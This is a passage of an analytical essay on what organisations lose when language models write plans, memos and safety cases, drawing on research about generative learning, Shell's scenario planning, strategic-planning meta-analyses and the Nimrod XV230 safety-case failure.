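# Automating plans, reports and consultations that made people deliberate

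## What producing a document does besides producing the document

Organisations write strategic plans, safety reports, explanations of new regulations and summaries of public consultations because people use them. A regulator checks the safety report, for example, and the finance department takes next year's budgets from the plan. Writing these documents also makes the writers find things out, argue with colleagues and settle on reasons. Language models can now produce the same documents without most of that work, and scholars of law, education and hiring have begun to ask what else is lost when people skip it.

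*How AI Can Cut Your Planning Cycle* (Tedesco, 2025) describes a common four-step process for producing a yearly plan. Leaders share a strategy with their teams, the teams respond with proposals, the leaders merge the proposals into one plan, and the teams make final changes and agree to it. At companies where Tedesco has worked, each step took days and sometimes weeks. Tedesco says AI tools cut that to a couple of hours.

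A company might have twenty managers spend six weeks on its annual plan. The next year, one of them gives a model the old plan, the sales figures and the chief executive's notes, and has a finished document by the end of the afternoon. If the new plan is at least as good as the old one, the company has saved up to 120 manager-weeks (in practice fewer, since nobody plans full time). Whether it has also lost something depends on what the planning did besides produce the document.

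Big meetings at Amazon used to open with everyone silently reading a six-page memo, typically written by the project's lead. Coulter (2026) writes that the memos were meant to clarify thinking, and that Amazon's leaders now encourage employees to let AI do the writing. Huynh (2026), in *On the Death of Amazon's Writing Culture*, repeats a story from someone who attended a recent review: two minutes into presenting a six-page document, a senior product manager was plainly reading it for the first time. The story is secondhand and concerns one meeting. The memo may well have been excellent, but the manager probably hadn't done the thinking that writing it would have required.

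### Three functions of the process

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, use the term "decoupling" for cases like that memo, where someone obtains a document without the human activity once needed to produce it. They distinguish three functions that this activity can serve.

A document's evidentiary function is to show qualities of its producer, such as effort, competence or commitment. A well-argued plan from a regional manager used to show the chief executive that the manager knew the region, because a manager who didn't would have struggled to write it. Economists call this costly signalling, and it works only while the signal is harder to fake than to produce honestly. A model removes most of that difference in difficulty. The people who judge documents feel the loss of this evidence immediately. The loss also affects managers who never use a model,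 since the chief executive can no longer tell who did.

The formative function of producing a document is its effect on the producers' knowledge, skill or deliberation. A manager who must explain why the region needs six more staff has to work out whether it does. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour give the example of trainee doctors, who have to pull scattered findings together and commit to an assessment when they write up a patient. Software that drafts the note can produce an accurate record without the trainee doing this work. The loss falls on the writers, especially novices, and on the institutions that develop their abilities. It becomes apparent late and in scattered places, because readers can't tell from a finished plan that its nominal author couldn't manage without it.

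The constitutive function of producing a document is to give it a status that depends on who produced it or how. For example, the words of a will are not a will unless the prescribed procedure was followed. Twenty managers who wrote a plan can call it theirs in a sense that they couldn't if a model had written the same text. When a model takes over the writing, recipients may not discover the loss of this status until somebody tells them how the document was produced, and the people who used to produce it lose that role.

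What Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call the output-oriented account opposes all three. On this account, only the quality of the text matters, so getting an equally good plan faster is pure gain. This is true of many documents. They accept that anyone who claims something is lost must explain why the old activity still matters once an automated alternative exists.

The decoupling described so far is first-order: the text is produced without the process, so it is no longer linked to what the process was evidence of, brought about or itself constituted. Second-order decoupling affects the institution around the text. When the only way to get a plan was to have twenty managers write one, nobody had to agree on why they did it. The finance director could treat it as a test of the managers, the head of operations could value it for making departments talk to each other, and the board could simply want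 a plan that the managers had put their names to. Once a shortcut exists, these purposes no longer all require the same process, and someone has to choose which ones to serve.

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour illustrate this with the autopen, a signing machine much older than language models. In 2011 President Obama, who was abroad, authorised the use of one to sign legislation. An autopen is enough if a signature only authenticates a decision the president has already made, but not if signing in person is part of how a bill becomes law. Nobody had to choose between these views while presidents signed by hand. The White House relied on a 2005 legal opinion that took the first view. The detailed reasons that US courts demand of federal agencies can be justified in two similar ways. When institutions try to repair such losses, Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect them to focus mostly on the evidentiary one.

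### How writing together informs and aligns a group

In an organisation, much of the formative function is collective, although it is easiest to picture for a single writer. The twenty managers' six weeks are a useful example.

People writing a document start by putting down their reasons. A manager can just say "We need a second warehouse" in conversation, but a written request needs volumes, a cost and a date. Limited writing time also forces the manager to leave out weaker requests. In *How I Use AI Without Outsourcing the Thinking*, Yoskovitz (2026) noticed that this pressure was missing from a set of AI-drafted strategic briefs for a client, which all opened with a section on how to read them. Yoskovitz argues that people who had to type the whole document themselves had to decide what mattered.

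Writing down the reasons for a plan exposes gaps in it. A manager may find that she has no figure for returned goods and have to ring somebody who does. When the leaders merge the proposals, they may find that two plans that looked sensible separately contradict each other, because sales assumes a product launch in March and engineering has it in June. A model can find that contradiction too, probably faster than a tired planner. But if it replaces both dates with "spring", the two managers may never learn that they disagreed.

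Sales and engineering have to talk to settle the date, and what they learn about each other stays useful afterward. When something breaks in October, the sales manager knows whom to call in engineering. Psychologists call this knowledge of who knows what transactive memory. People who have argued over a plan, winning some points and losing others, also find it harder to disown. The four-step process that Tedesco describes has a separate stage for this, called buy-in.

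If all the steps work, the company's members come to share an understanding of the situation, the priorities and the reasons that lets them act consistently without further instruction. Often the steps won't all work, because managers pad their requests, trade favours and copy last year's text, and six weeks of that doesn't produce a shared understanding. Joint writing could inform a group through these steps, but whether it does in a given organisation is an empirical question.

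There is a little direct evidence on what happens to these steps when each person works with their own model. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026), three teams of four AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper, with whatever help they liked from Claude, ChatGPT or Copilot. All three teams reported that the tools produced text faster than members could assess it together. One participant said, "AI is a multiplier for personal work, not team work." One team struggled to follow a summary from Claude because it was so full of unexplained acronyms.

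Silent observers logged 33 exchanges between the teams and the AI tools. Teams accepted one output and modified five. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27, though they were overloaded and may have missed some. Meanwhile, an automated pipeline wrote a complete draft on the same problem without human involvement. Sankaran and Banerjee had no comparison group working without AI, so the deadline alone might explain the pattern, which they offer as a hypothesis.

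### What experiments show about people who compose

For individuals the evidence is much better, and most of it predates language models. Psychologists have long known that people remember material they produce better than material they read, which is called the generation effect. In the classic experiment, one group reads the pair "winter, snow" and another sees "winter" followed by an S and three blanks to fill in. The second group remembers "snow" better. In *The generation effect* (2007), Bertsch and colleagues pooled 445 results from 86 studies and put the benefit at 0.40 standard deviations. In *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues later used 310 experiments to compare explanations of the effect.

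*Text Generation Benefits Learning* (Schindler and Richter, 2023) pooled 20 studies, with 3,551 participants, that used whole texts, which are somewhat closer to a yearly plan than word pairs are. People who generated the text scored higher than those who read it, with a Hedges' g of 0.41 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.52). Hedges' g is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who generated the text did better than about 66 per cent of those who read it. Extra study time did not explain the benefit.

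The comparison fits the planning case fairly well because the control group read the same text that the others generated, just as a careful manager reads a plan written by a model. A manager who never opens the plan presumably learns even less.

The details are less encouraging. "Generating" a text in these studies mostly meant filling in missing letters or words or putting scrambled sentences in order, rather than composing an argument. Studies published after 2000 found a smaller effect (0.28) than earlier ones (0.63). For texts above 900 words, the estimate was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The very few results on understanding beyond what the text stated outright gave an estimate of 0.21, with an interval that includes zero.

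Research on writing-to-learn, in which pupils write about a subject to learn it, tests something closer to real composition. Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay's *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (2020) combines 56 experiments and quasi-experiments with 6,235 school pupils. Pupils whose lessons included writing scored 0.30 standard deviations higher, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.41. Clearing House Unterricht's *Individual findings of the meta-analysis at a glance* (2023) gives 0.42 for argumentative writing, the kind most like a plan, but that figure rests on seven studies and does not differ reliably from those for other kinds of writing. Wexler, in *The Writing Effect*, cautions that the results are mixed.

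Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023) describes one experiment in which 73 tenth-graders wrote a textbook article on biotechnology for younger students. Two of the four classes then wrote a newspaper article developing the same ideas, while the other two copied from the board or filled in worksheets for the same length of time. The two groups scored alike after the first task, but the classes that wrote the second article led by 0.70 standard deviations after the second task and by 1.09 eight weeks later. These effects are large but come from only four classes, so the pooled figure of 0.30 is the safer guide.

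All of these findings concern individuals, nearly all of them pupils or students. Even for college students, the evidence is incomplete. IES's *Meta-analysis of College Writing Interventions on Writing and Learning Outcomes* (2024), a US government grant to synthesize that research, runs until mid-2027. The experiments make it likely that a manager who writes a plan learns somewhat more about its contents than one who reads it, but they did not measure whether writing a plan helps a group of managers agree.

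Using a model does not by itself determine whether writing gives the writer new ideas. *How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation* (Umarova, Wise and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 29 college students wrote one essay with an assistant that proposed the next sentence and another with one that asked Socratic questions. The type of assistant mattered less than what the student did with it. Students who explored ideas actively gained new ones with either assistant, while two students got little even from the Socratic one, because they sorted its questions by topic and edited them into prose.

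### Two objections that are easy to confuse

People who complain about AI-written plans and reports usually have one of two problems in mind. The first is that the document may contain errors, such as an invented source, a misread figure or an omitted hazard. The second is that nobody in the organisation understands the document, even if it is entirely correct.

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) points out that a defense of human learning based only on the first objection weakens as models improve. Yao therefore imagines an AI that carries out any specified task flawlessly but has no authority to decide which goals to pursue or who answers for the result. Even then, a manager could approve an elegant market analysis without knowing which assumptions make it plausible, or be unable to tell whether a generated plan serves the right goal. Yao's argument is conceptual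 and includes no data on how often this happens. Yao also accepts that people can lose many skills without harm, such as calculating with logarithm tables.

Better models may even make the second problem worse, because mistakes sometimes make people think. One student in Umarova and colleagues' study received an awkward suggestion about road networks for an essay on climate change, wondered what it could mean, and ended up researching city planning. The student might have accepted a smoother suggestion without thinking about it. But a better model can also explain a plan to anyone who asks. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, reports a theoretical model in which managers who use AI as a shortcut under time pressure gradually weaken their judgement, while those who must explain and defend their decisions may strengthen it.

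Evidence for the second objection has to come from the people who produce the document, not from the document itself. Sankaran and Banerjee describe a field experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap in which pairs talked a problem through and then had Copilot draft a document from the transcript. These documents scored almost five points lower on a 22-point scale. That result bears on the first objection, but it doesn't show what the pairs knew afterwards, and higher scores wouldn't have shown that either.

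A few recent studies test what writers remember, but only weakly. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) asked participants three days later what topic they had written about, which is an easy question, and many never returned to answer. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), a discussion of AI in scholarship, covers an essay-writing study in which people who first wrote unaided seemed to recall more than people who began with an AI model, but that comparison had only 18 participants.

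A convincing test for the twenty managers would compare companies, or divisions of one company, that write their plan together with others that receive one from a model. Independent judges would confirm that the two sets of plans were equally good. Some weeks later, the researchers would take the documents away and question each manager alone. They would check whether the managers can name the top priorities, whether their lists match, and whether they can say what the company decided against and why. They would also present an event the plan did not cover, such as a supplier going bankrupt, and see whether the managers make compatible choices and know whom to call.

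The test should also let the second group use the weeks it saved. Managers who spent that time with customers, or spent an hour of it arguing over the model's draft, might do just as well as the first group. If they did, and the plans were equally good, the second objection would fail for that company, because the six weeks of planning would have given the first group no advantage.

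## Corporate strategic planning, from Shell's scenarios to plans written by AI

The best-known attempt to use planning to educate managers took place at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the early 1970s. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) is an account by the economist who led it. Since 1965 Shell had planned with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead and covered everything from the oil well to the petrol station. It depended on forecasts, which work well as long as the future resembles the past. Internal studies suggested that it soon wouldn't, because oil was about to change from a buyers' to a sellers' market and prices would jump. In 1971 Shell's planners began to experiment with scenarios, which describe several different, internally consistent futures.

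### How Shell's planners changed their goal

The first scenarios were a disappointment. They combined obvious uncertainties, such as fast or slow economic growth, and put numbers on the results, but top managers saw nothing in them to act on. The managers were used to uncertainty, since they routinely decided whether to risk $50 million on exploration. But in drilling decisions they could reason from geological theories and comparable sites, and the scenarios gave them no equivalent.

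The planners then worked out what each party to the oil trade would want. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money but would begin to run down its reserves, so it would want higher prices. By September 1972 the planners had six scenarios in two families. The A family included a supply crisis in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The B family assumed that enough oil would be available, and was meant to show managers what that assumption required.

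The planners called one of the B scenarios "three miracles". For it to come true, oil companies had to make huge finds in every promising region at once. Producer countries had to pump as much as consumers wanted and save money that inflation would erode. Supply also had to continue without interruption by war or accident, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of a sufficient find at 30 per cent for each region. If the regions are independent, the chance of sufficient finds in all of just three regions is under 3 per cent.

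This got top management's attention, and the planners went on to present the scenarios to the next level of managers, explaining their reasoning in long meetings. The managers liked what they heard, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on it. The scenarios were largely right, since the oil embargo came in the autumn of 1973, even earlier than in the A family of scenarios.

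Wack concluded that the planners had the wrong goal. Managers make decisions using a mental model, a picture of how their world works that they have built from experience. A report that doesn't change this picture is like "water on a stone". The planners' goal therefore moved "from producing a 'good' document to changing the image of reality" in decision makers' heads.

Shell's planners started the 1973 scenarios from what each group of managers cared about. They told exploration and production managers that they would soon lose most of their concessions. They told refiners and marketers, who were used to demand growing faster than the economy, that demand would now grow more slowly. Some managers still hoped the crisis would come later, so the planners added two "phantom" scenarios that delayed it by five and fifteen years, roughly the times needed to bring a new oil facility into service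 and to pay it off. Managers could use these scenarios to work out how much they would regret having prepared too early. Managers had to rebuild their mental models themselves, and the planners could only supply good material for doing so.

Wack thinks it worked. When the embargo came, Shell companies from Finland to New Zealand knew what the planners meant by "the rapids" and could adapt their operations without waiting for instructions from the centre. That is very close to shared understanding as defined earlier. But Wack was judging his own work, and he had no comparison company and no record of what managers believed before and after. He also says the events of October 1973 convinced any managers who still had doubts, and those events presumably had the same effect at Shell's competitors.

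A small expert staff wrote Shell's scenarios, not the managers. If the managers learned anything, they learned it from meetings built around their own assumptions and from working out what the scenarios meant for their businesses. A language model could probably draft similar scenarios today, and the meetings could go ahead much as they did in 1973.

### The consultants who were too popular

Shell later tried to spread better planning through a small internal consultancy, which Kees van der Heijden set up with two other senior planners. In *Strategy Reviews as Learning*, Arie de Geus, a former head of planning at Shell, describes how the consultancy worked.

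A unit usually called in the consultants about a long-unsolved problem. Two of them interviewed 15 to 25 people, one at a time and anonymously. They liked to open by asking which three questions the manager would put to the oracle of Delphi. People seemed almost relieved that somebody wanted their views and doubts instead of their recommendations. From hundreds of pages of notes, the consultants extracted the jobs that needed doing, the beliefs that nobody questioned and the dilemmas that split the management team. One regular belief was that Shell was only good at big business. After about the twelfth interview, the consultants found hardly any new jobs.

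The management team then met to go through the results, with quotations from the interviews on a screen. Tempers could take a couple of hours to cool. After that, the managers wrote their ideas on magnetic hexagons and moved them around a whiteboard until they had a map they all accepted. De Geus thinks the team should then turn the map into a computer model and try out decisions on it. He warns against letting a specialist build the model alone, although everyone involved is tempted to allow it. Managers who don't recognise the model as their own picture of the business will at best try to win at it instead of learning from it.

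The consultants worked with some 40 operating companies and business units in four years. Demand was so high that top management began to worry that operating managers were abdicating their responsibilities by calling in the consultants whenever they met a real difficulty.

The worry was at least partly justified. Many difficult decisions did follow from the reviews, so the units got something for their money. But when Shell checked a number of them two or three years later, de Geus reports, there was no trace left of the more disciplined methods that the consultants had introduced. The managers had solved one problem with help and had not become better at solving the next. (They may still have understood their own business better than before, which the checks apparently did not cover.)

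These consultants worked hard to make managers do the thinking themselves, but the habit didn't last. A model that gives managers a finished plan is unlikely to do more for their planning skills.

### Prepared minds and tribal rituals

Beinhocker and Kaplan (2003), in *The Real Value of Strategic Planning*, made a similar case for companies in general. They found that managers make few truly strategic decisions during formal planning. The companies that benefited used planning as a learning tool to create "prepared minds", meaning executives who understand the business and the assumptions behind its strategy well enough to react quickly to unexpected events. Eisenhower's remark about plans and planning makes much the same point.

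McKinsey Quarterly's *Tired of strategic planning?* sets out the same finding in more detail, drawing on research into planning at 30 companies and work with more than 50 others. It recommends strategy meetings of no more than ten people, separate from budget discussions, because short-term financial targets otherwise dominate. It suggests that a chief executive spend 20 to 30 days a year on these meetings. It says heads of business units can get help from staff and consultants but cannot outsource strategy-making, because the people who carry out a strategy must also make it.

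The article also says a chief executive can use strategy reviews to judge the management team. It advises against detailed templates because they make it hard to tell real strategists from people who are merely good at filling in forms. Language models are extremely good at filling in forms, so they could make this even harder.

This is weak evidence. The main example of a prepared mind is GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, which reacted to possible acquisitions faster than its competitors. The article attributes part of that speed to GE Capital's planning process, but it could have had many other causes. Nobody tested what the executives at the 30 companies knew, or compared them with executives who had skipped the meetings.

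Most companies don't seem to get even this much. One executive told the researchers that planning was like a "primitive tribal ritual", with a lot of dancing and waving of feathers and an almost mystical hope that something good would come of it. Another told Beinhocker and Kaplan, "We pretend to make strategy and they pretend to follow it." *Strategic Planning Research* (Wolf and Floyd, 2013), a review of three decades of studies, mentions a large survey in which only 11 per cent of managers were satisfied with the results of strategic planning.

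The management scholar Henry Mintzberg thinks such complaints are to be expected. In *Rethinking Strategic Planning*, Mintzberg (1994) defines planning narrowly, as a formal procedure that breaks strategy-making into steps and produces an integrated set of decisions, so going to a mountain retreat to talk about strategy doesn't count. He objects to this procedure and calls "strategic planning" an oxymoron.

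Mintzberg argued that because a plan fixes a course of action, it makes sense only if the organisation can control its surroundings, predict them or assume that they will stay the same. Forecasters are especially bad at predicting sudden breaks such as new technologies and price jumps, which is when a company most needs a new strategy. He also argued that strategies don't arrive on schedule, and mocked the idea that a company's strategy could appear on 1 June and go to the board on the 15th while its competitors waited until the 16th to act.

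Another concerns detachment. Formal planning separates the people who think from the people who act, and gives the thinkers tidy numerical summaries. He says a forest looks like a green carpet from a helicopter. Executives who see their company this way usually end up with no strategy, because good strategies develop from the details.

He also argues that formal planning weakens managers' commitment, because it takes strategy out of their hands. General Electric had the best-known planning system in America until Jack Welch took over and scrapped it in the early 1980s. The head of its major appliance business then spoke of taking the business back from "an isolated bureaucracy" of planners.

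Decoupling in corporate planning is older than AI. General Electric's managers already had a staff to produce plans for them. If a company's planners write the plan from spreadsheets and its managers skim it before the board meeting, the company loses little understanding when a language model replaces the planners. In both Mintzberg's argument and the prepared-minds finding, real strategy is made outside formal planning, but they differ on whether formal meetings can prepare people for it.

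### What the studies of performance measure

If planning prepares minds, organisations that plan should do better. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) pooled 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies. The average correlation between planning and performance was 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.27). If both measures follow bell curves, then in a randomly chosen pair of organisations, the one that plans more will also perform better about 57 times in 100.

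Even that may overstate the link between planning and performance. In most of the studies, both scores came from the same survey, so a manager who thinks well of her organisation might rate both highly. Studies that used separate sources found significantly weaker correlations. One of two statistical tests found signs of publication bias, but the other didn't.

The figures for participation fit poorly with the view that deliberation makes planning useful. Most of the studies measured how formal the planning was, while seven measured how widely people took part. Participation had a significantly weaker link with performance than formality did. George and colleagues' statistical model predicts a correlation of about 0.4 between formal planning and performance in private American firms when one survey supplies all the data and performance means reaching goals. The prediction drops to about 0.12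 if the study measures participation instead and takes performance from a separate source.

This is evidence against the simple view that involving more people improves a plan. It is weaker evidence against the idea of prepared minds, because inviting more stakeholders doesn't necessarily make the people in charge think harder. Comprehensive planning, in which people weigh many options before they choose, did about as well as formal planning.

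*Meta‐analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (Hamann, Halw and Guenther, 2023) used a much larger set of 183 samples, also corrected for measurement error, and again found a positive correlation. According to *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023), a summary from TU Dresden, the university of two of the researchers, the correlation is stronger in large firms, in manufacturing and in organisations that face an uncertain environment. The finding about uncertain environments makes sense if planning helps by preparing people for surprises. Mintzberg's argument about prediction would suggest a weaker correlation there, because plans should go out of date fastest. But the size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure planning and performance. Boyd's earlier meta-analysis, *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, covered 2,496 organisations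 and found modest correlations amid extensive measurement problems.

Correlations like these can't show that planning improves performance. A profitable company can afford planning retreats, and good managers may both plan carefully and run their organizations well. George and colleagues refer to planning's "impact", but they also call for experiments and for comparisons of public bodies before and after planning reforms.

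Even if planning improves performance, the correlation between the two doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the plan, because money goes to the right projects, or from what managers learned while making it. If the whole benefit comes from the plan, an AI model that writes an equally good one preserves it.

Grant's 2003 case studies of eight oil majors found that central planning departments had largely stopped doing the planning. As Wolf and Floyd summarise it, the departments now helped business units plan for themselves and kept them talking to each other. The companies valued planning for this communication. This is useful evidence of what oil companies think they get from planning, but they could be wrong.

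### Does taking part matter, or is it enough to be told?

The most useful measurements for this question come from Ketokivi and Castañer's *Strategic Planning as an Integrative Device* (2004), a study of 164 manufacturing plants in five countries and three industries. They asked middle managers to rate the importance of various goals, and used the answers to measure position bias, the tendency of managers to put their own unit's goals above those of the whole organisation. For example, a quality manager might rate quality highest while a production manager rates cost highest. Some position bias is useful, since companies appoint people to look after particular things, but too much leaves a plant's units working towards different goals.

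The researchers then looked at whether managers had taken part in strategic planning, and whether anyone had told them the agreed priorities afterwards. This tests the formative function far better than profits do, because it measures what managers think and whether their views match.

An earlier working paper from the project, *Planning as an Integrative Device* (2003), also covers 164 plants in five countries and three industries, with three middle managers answering in each plant. It found strong position bias, which communication reduced but involvement did not. Taken at face value, this suggests that a company could have a model write the plan, explain it well and get the same agreement on priorities without anyone taking part in planning.

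The published article concluded instead that participation and communication are complements, meaning that each reduces position bias more when the other is present. The two results can be reconciled. A statistical model that assumes participation has the same effect in every plant estimates its average effect, while one that lets the effect depend on communication can show that participation helps in some plants and does little in others.

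Taking part might, for example, lower a manager's bias by two points if the company communicates the final plan and have no effect if it doesn't. If a quarter of plants communicate well, the average effect would then be half a point, which a study of 164 plants could easily miss. A change in whether the analysis took communication into account would explain why the conclusion changed while the number of plants stayed the same. This is an inference, though, and the researchers may have changed other things between the two versions.

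In *How should a strategic planning process be managed?*, Castañer (2011) explains why the two might reinforce each other. People who take part get a broader view of the organisation and see how their tasks depend on other people's. When top management later tells them what it decided, they feel it has acknowledged their contribution, even if the plan doesn't follow their advice. Castañer calls this a kind of quid pro quo.

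These two mechanisms have different consequences for AI. If acknowledgement is what matters, a company could ask its managers for their views, have a model write the plan and then report back to them. It would matter little who wrote the plan, although managers might feel less acknowledged once they learned that only a model had read their contributions. If managers have to see how their work depends on other people's, they need to encounter the conflicts themselves, and a model that resolves those conflicts without telling them prevents this.

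Jarzabkowski and Balogun (2009), in *The Practice and Process of Delivering Integration through Strategic Planning*, favour the second explanation. They followed a multinational that introduced a new planning system to bring its European business units closer together. They argue that bringing people together was not enough, because the units wanted different things. A common strategy emerged only as the units negotiated and compromised. Powerful units felt that the new process subordinated them, so they resisted it and got parts of it changed. Weaker units felt more included than before and accepted a lesser role. The study covers only one company, and the agreement partly reflected who had power. But the powerful units seem unlikely to have accepted a plan they had no chance to contest.

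The position-bias studies also have limits. Ketokivi and Castañer took account of other ways of coordinating a plant, such as committees across departments, but they did not assign plants to involve their managers in planning, so the plants that did may have had managers who already got on well. Agreement on priorities is also only part of shared understanding. Managers can all put cost first without knowing why the company chose it, and then disagree when something happens that the plan didn't cover.

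Still, if the 2004 result is right, making a plan with AI and without participation loses whatever participation would have added, even if the plan is communicated well. The size of that loss depends on the company. In a plant that never told its managers the outcome of planning, a clearly explained AI plan could well be an improvement.

### Plans written by AI

Companies now use language models throughout this kind of work, including for the yearly plans, client briefs and Amazon memos described earlier. The accounts of these cases come from people who plan or advise for a living, and they wrote mainly about the speed and quality of the writing. None of them measured what managers understood when the work was done.

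Some of the work an AI model can take over never taught managers much. At Shell, the consultants usually sorted the interview notes in a late-night session without the management team. A model could sort them in minutes, and the managers would still have to confront the results together. It could also test a plan against dozens of scenarios, or challenge a belief that nobody in the company questions.

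Communication may improve as well. Middle managers traditionally receive a yearly plan as a slide deck and perhaps a speech. A model can explain the same plan to a warehouse manager in terms of warehouses and answer her questions at any hour. If position bias falls mostly because managers are told about the plan, as the 2003 working paper suggests, this could make up for much of the lost participation. However, the model's explanations may not match top management's actual reasons, particularly if a model wrote the plan and so top management never worked out any.

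The greater risk is losing the stage at which managers used to argue. De Geus's warning about models from the back office applies here almost unchanged. Managers receive a picture of their business that somebody else made, and they don't treat it as their own.

When AI writes the plans, chief executives also learn less about their managers from strategy reviews, though perhaps the loss is smaller than they fear. Chuck Knight, who ran the manufacturer Emerson for 27 years, led famously combative reviews. A manager who had not thought about the plan would have struggled in one, even if a model had written the plan well.

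No published study appears to compare managers' understanding, agreement or commitment after an AI-written plan with that after a plan they made together. The closest evidence is the field experiment at Gap, which graded documents, and the work Nordqvist reports on managers' judgement, which is a theoretical model. Firms are therefore changing how they plan without knowing whether the old process had the benefit that Wack and de Geus claimed for it.

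A company with many plants could extend the test proposed earlier, which compares jointly written plans with plans from a model. Within each group, it could explain the finished plan carefully at some plants and only circulate it at others, then give managers the same kind of questionnaire that Ketokivi and Castañer used. If position bias were equally low in both groups at the plants where the company had explained the plan carefully, that would be good evidence that managers can agree on priorities without taking part in setting them.

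## Safety cases: the Nimrod aircraft and nuclear licensing documents drafted by AI

When managers don't understand their company's plan, the usual cost is money. When the people who run an aircraft fleet or a nuclear plant don't understand its hazards, the cost can be lives. In several dangerous industries, regulators therefore ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain has used safety cases for military aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. American reactor companies submit something similar, a safety analysis report. (AI developers have begun to write safety cases for their own models, which a later section covers.)

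### What goes into a safety case

A safety case describes the system and how people will use it, then lists the hazards. For a fuel tank next to a hot pipe, the hazard is fire, and possible causes include a leaking coupling or damaged insulation. The writers have to work out how likely each cause is, how bad the result would be and what guards against it, such as a leak detector or a fire extinguisher. They support these judgments with inspection records, tests and calculations. Finally, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and answer for that decision.

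Operators usually know their own systems better than a regulator does. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases for military aircraft, therefore makes operators responsible for finding and controlling the risks of what they do. The alternative is for regulators to write detailed rules and check that everyone follows them. A convincing safety case also has an evidentiary function, because the regulator can take it as a sign that the operator understands the system. It has a formative function if building it helps the operator's staff understand the system better.

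Some experienced people think the formative function is essential. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts evidence from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. An assistant chief inspector of railways told Cullen that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", and that the process wouldn't work unless companies did it in-house and involved everyone. A report that Cullen commissioned argued that employees would be more committed to a safety case they had helped to produce than one they had only been told about. This evidence was opinion, unlike the studies of factory managers in the previous section, which measured the same contrast.

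### How the Nimrod got its safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in flight. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. The fire broke out in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher, as Haddon-Cave (2013) explains in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*.

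Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, reprinted by a training company as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a very hot duct. The manufacturer had fitted one hot duct in about 1969, another in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so the aircraft had flown with this combination for some 17 years.

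The safety case should have caught it. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that the work took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000.

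BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire at the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's project team then settled the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

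The project team had given the job to a relatively junior person with little supervision. The team had not read BAE's reports carefully or followed its own safety management plan. Haddon-Cave called it sloppy and complacent, and wrote that it had "outsourced its thinking".

The crews who flew and repaired the Nimrod at its base, RAF Kinloss, had no part in its safety case, and very few of them knew the case existed. After the accident, the head of Air Command, Clive Loader, said any review of the case must involve these crews, because they knew most about how the RAF operated the aircraft and had the greatest personal interest in its safety.

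In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call". Work on the safety case still had four months left, so there was time to look at the ducts again.

### Outsourcing, and the belief that the aircraft was safe anyway

BAE Systems had left the fatal hazard, H73, open, and the ministry's own team, which was responsible for the aircraft, gave it the wrong final rating. Keeping the work in-house, as Haddon-Cave's remark about outsourced thinking suggests the ministry should have done, would therefore not necessarily have prevented the mistake.

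Haddon-Cave also blamed what he called a general malaise. The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. People who believe this have little reason to look hard for hazards, so an in-house team with the same belief might well have produced an equally bad document.

Most of the flying record was also a poor guide to the risk of a fire during refuelling, a limitation that a competent safety case would have noted. Roughly 20 of those 30 years came before the manufacturer fitted the permanent refuelling equipment, and the RAF only began to use the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s.

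The project team also had to cope with years of reorganisation at the ministry, which the review describes in the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. The ministry's logistics branch had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years. An airworthiness review in 1998 had warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and too much to do, but officials dismissed it as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The project team's leader told Haddon-Cave that he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of management above him. Haddon-Cave considers these pressures a significant cause of the accident, but not an excuse for it.

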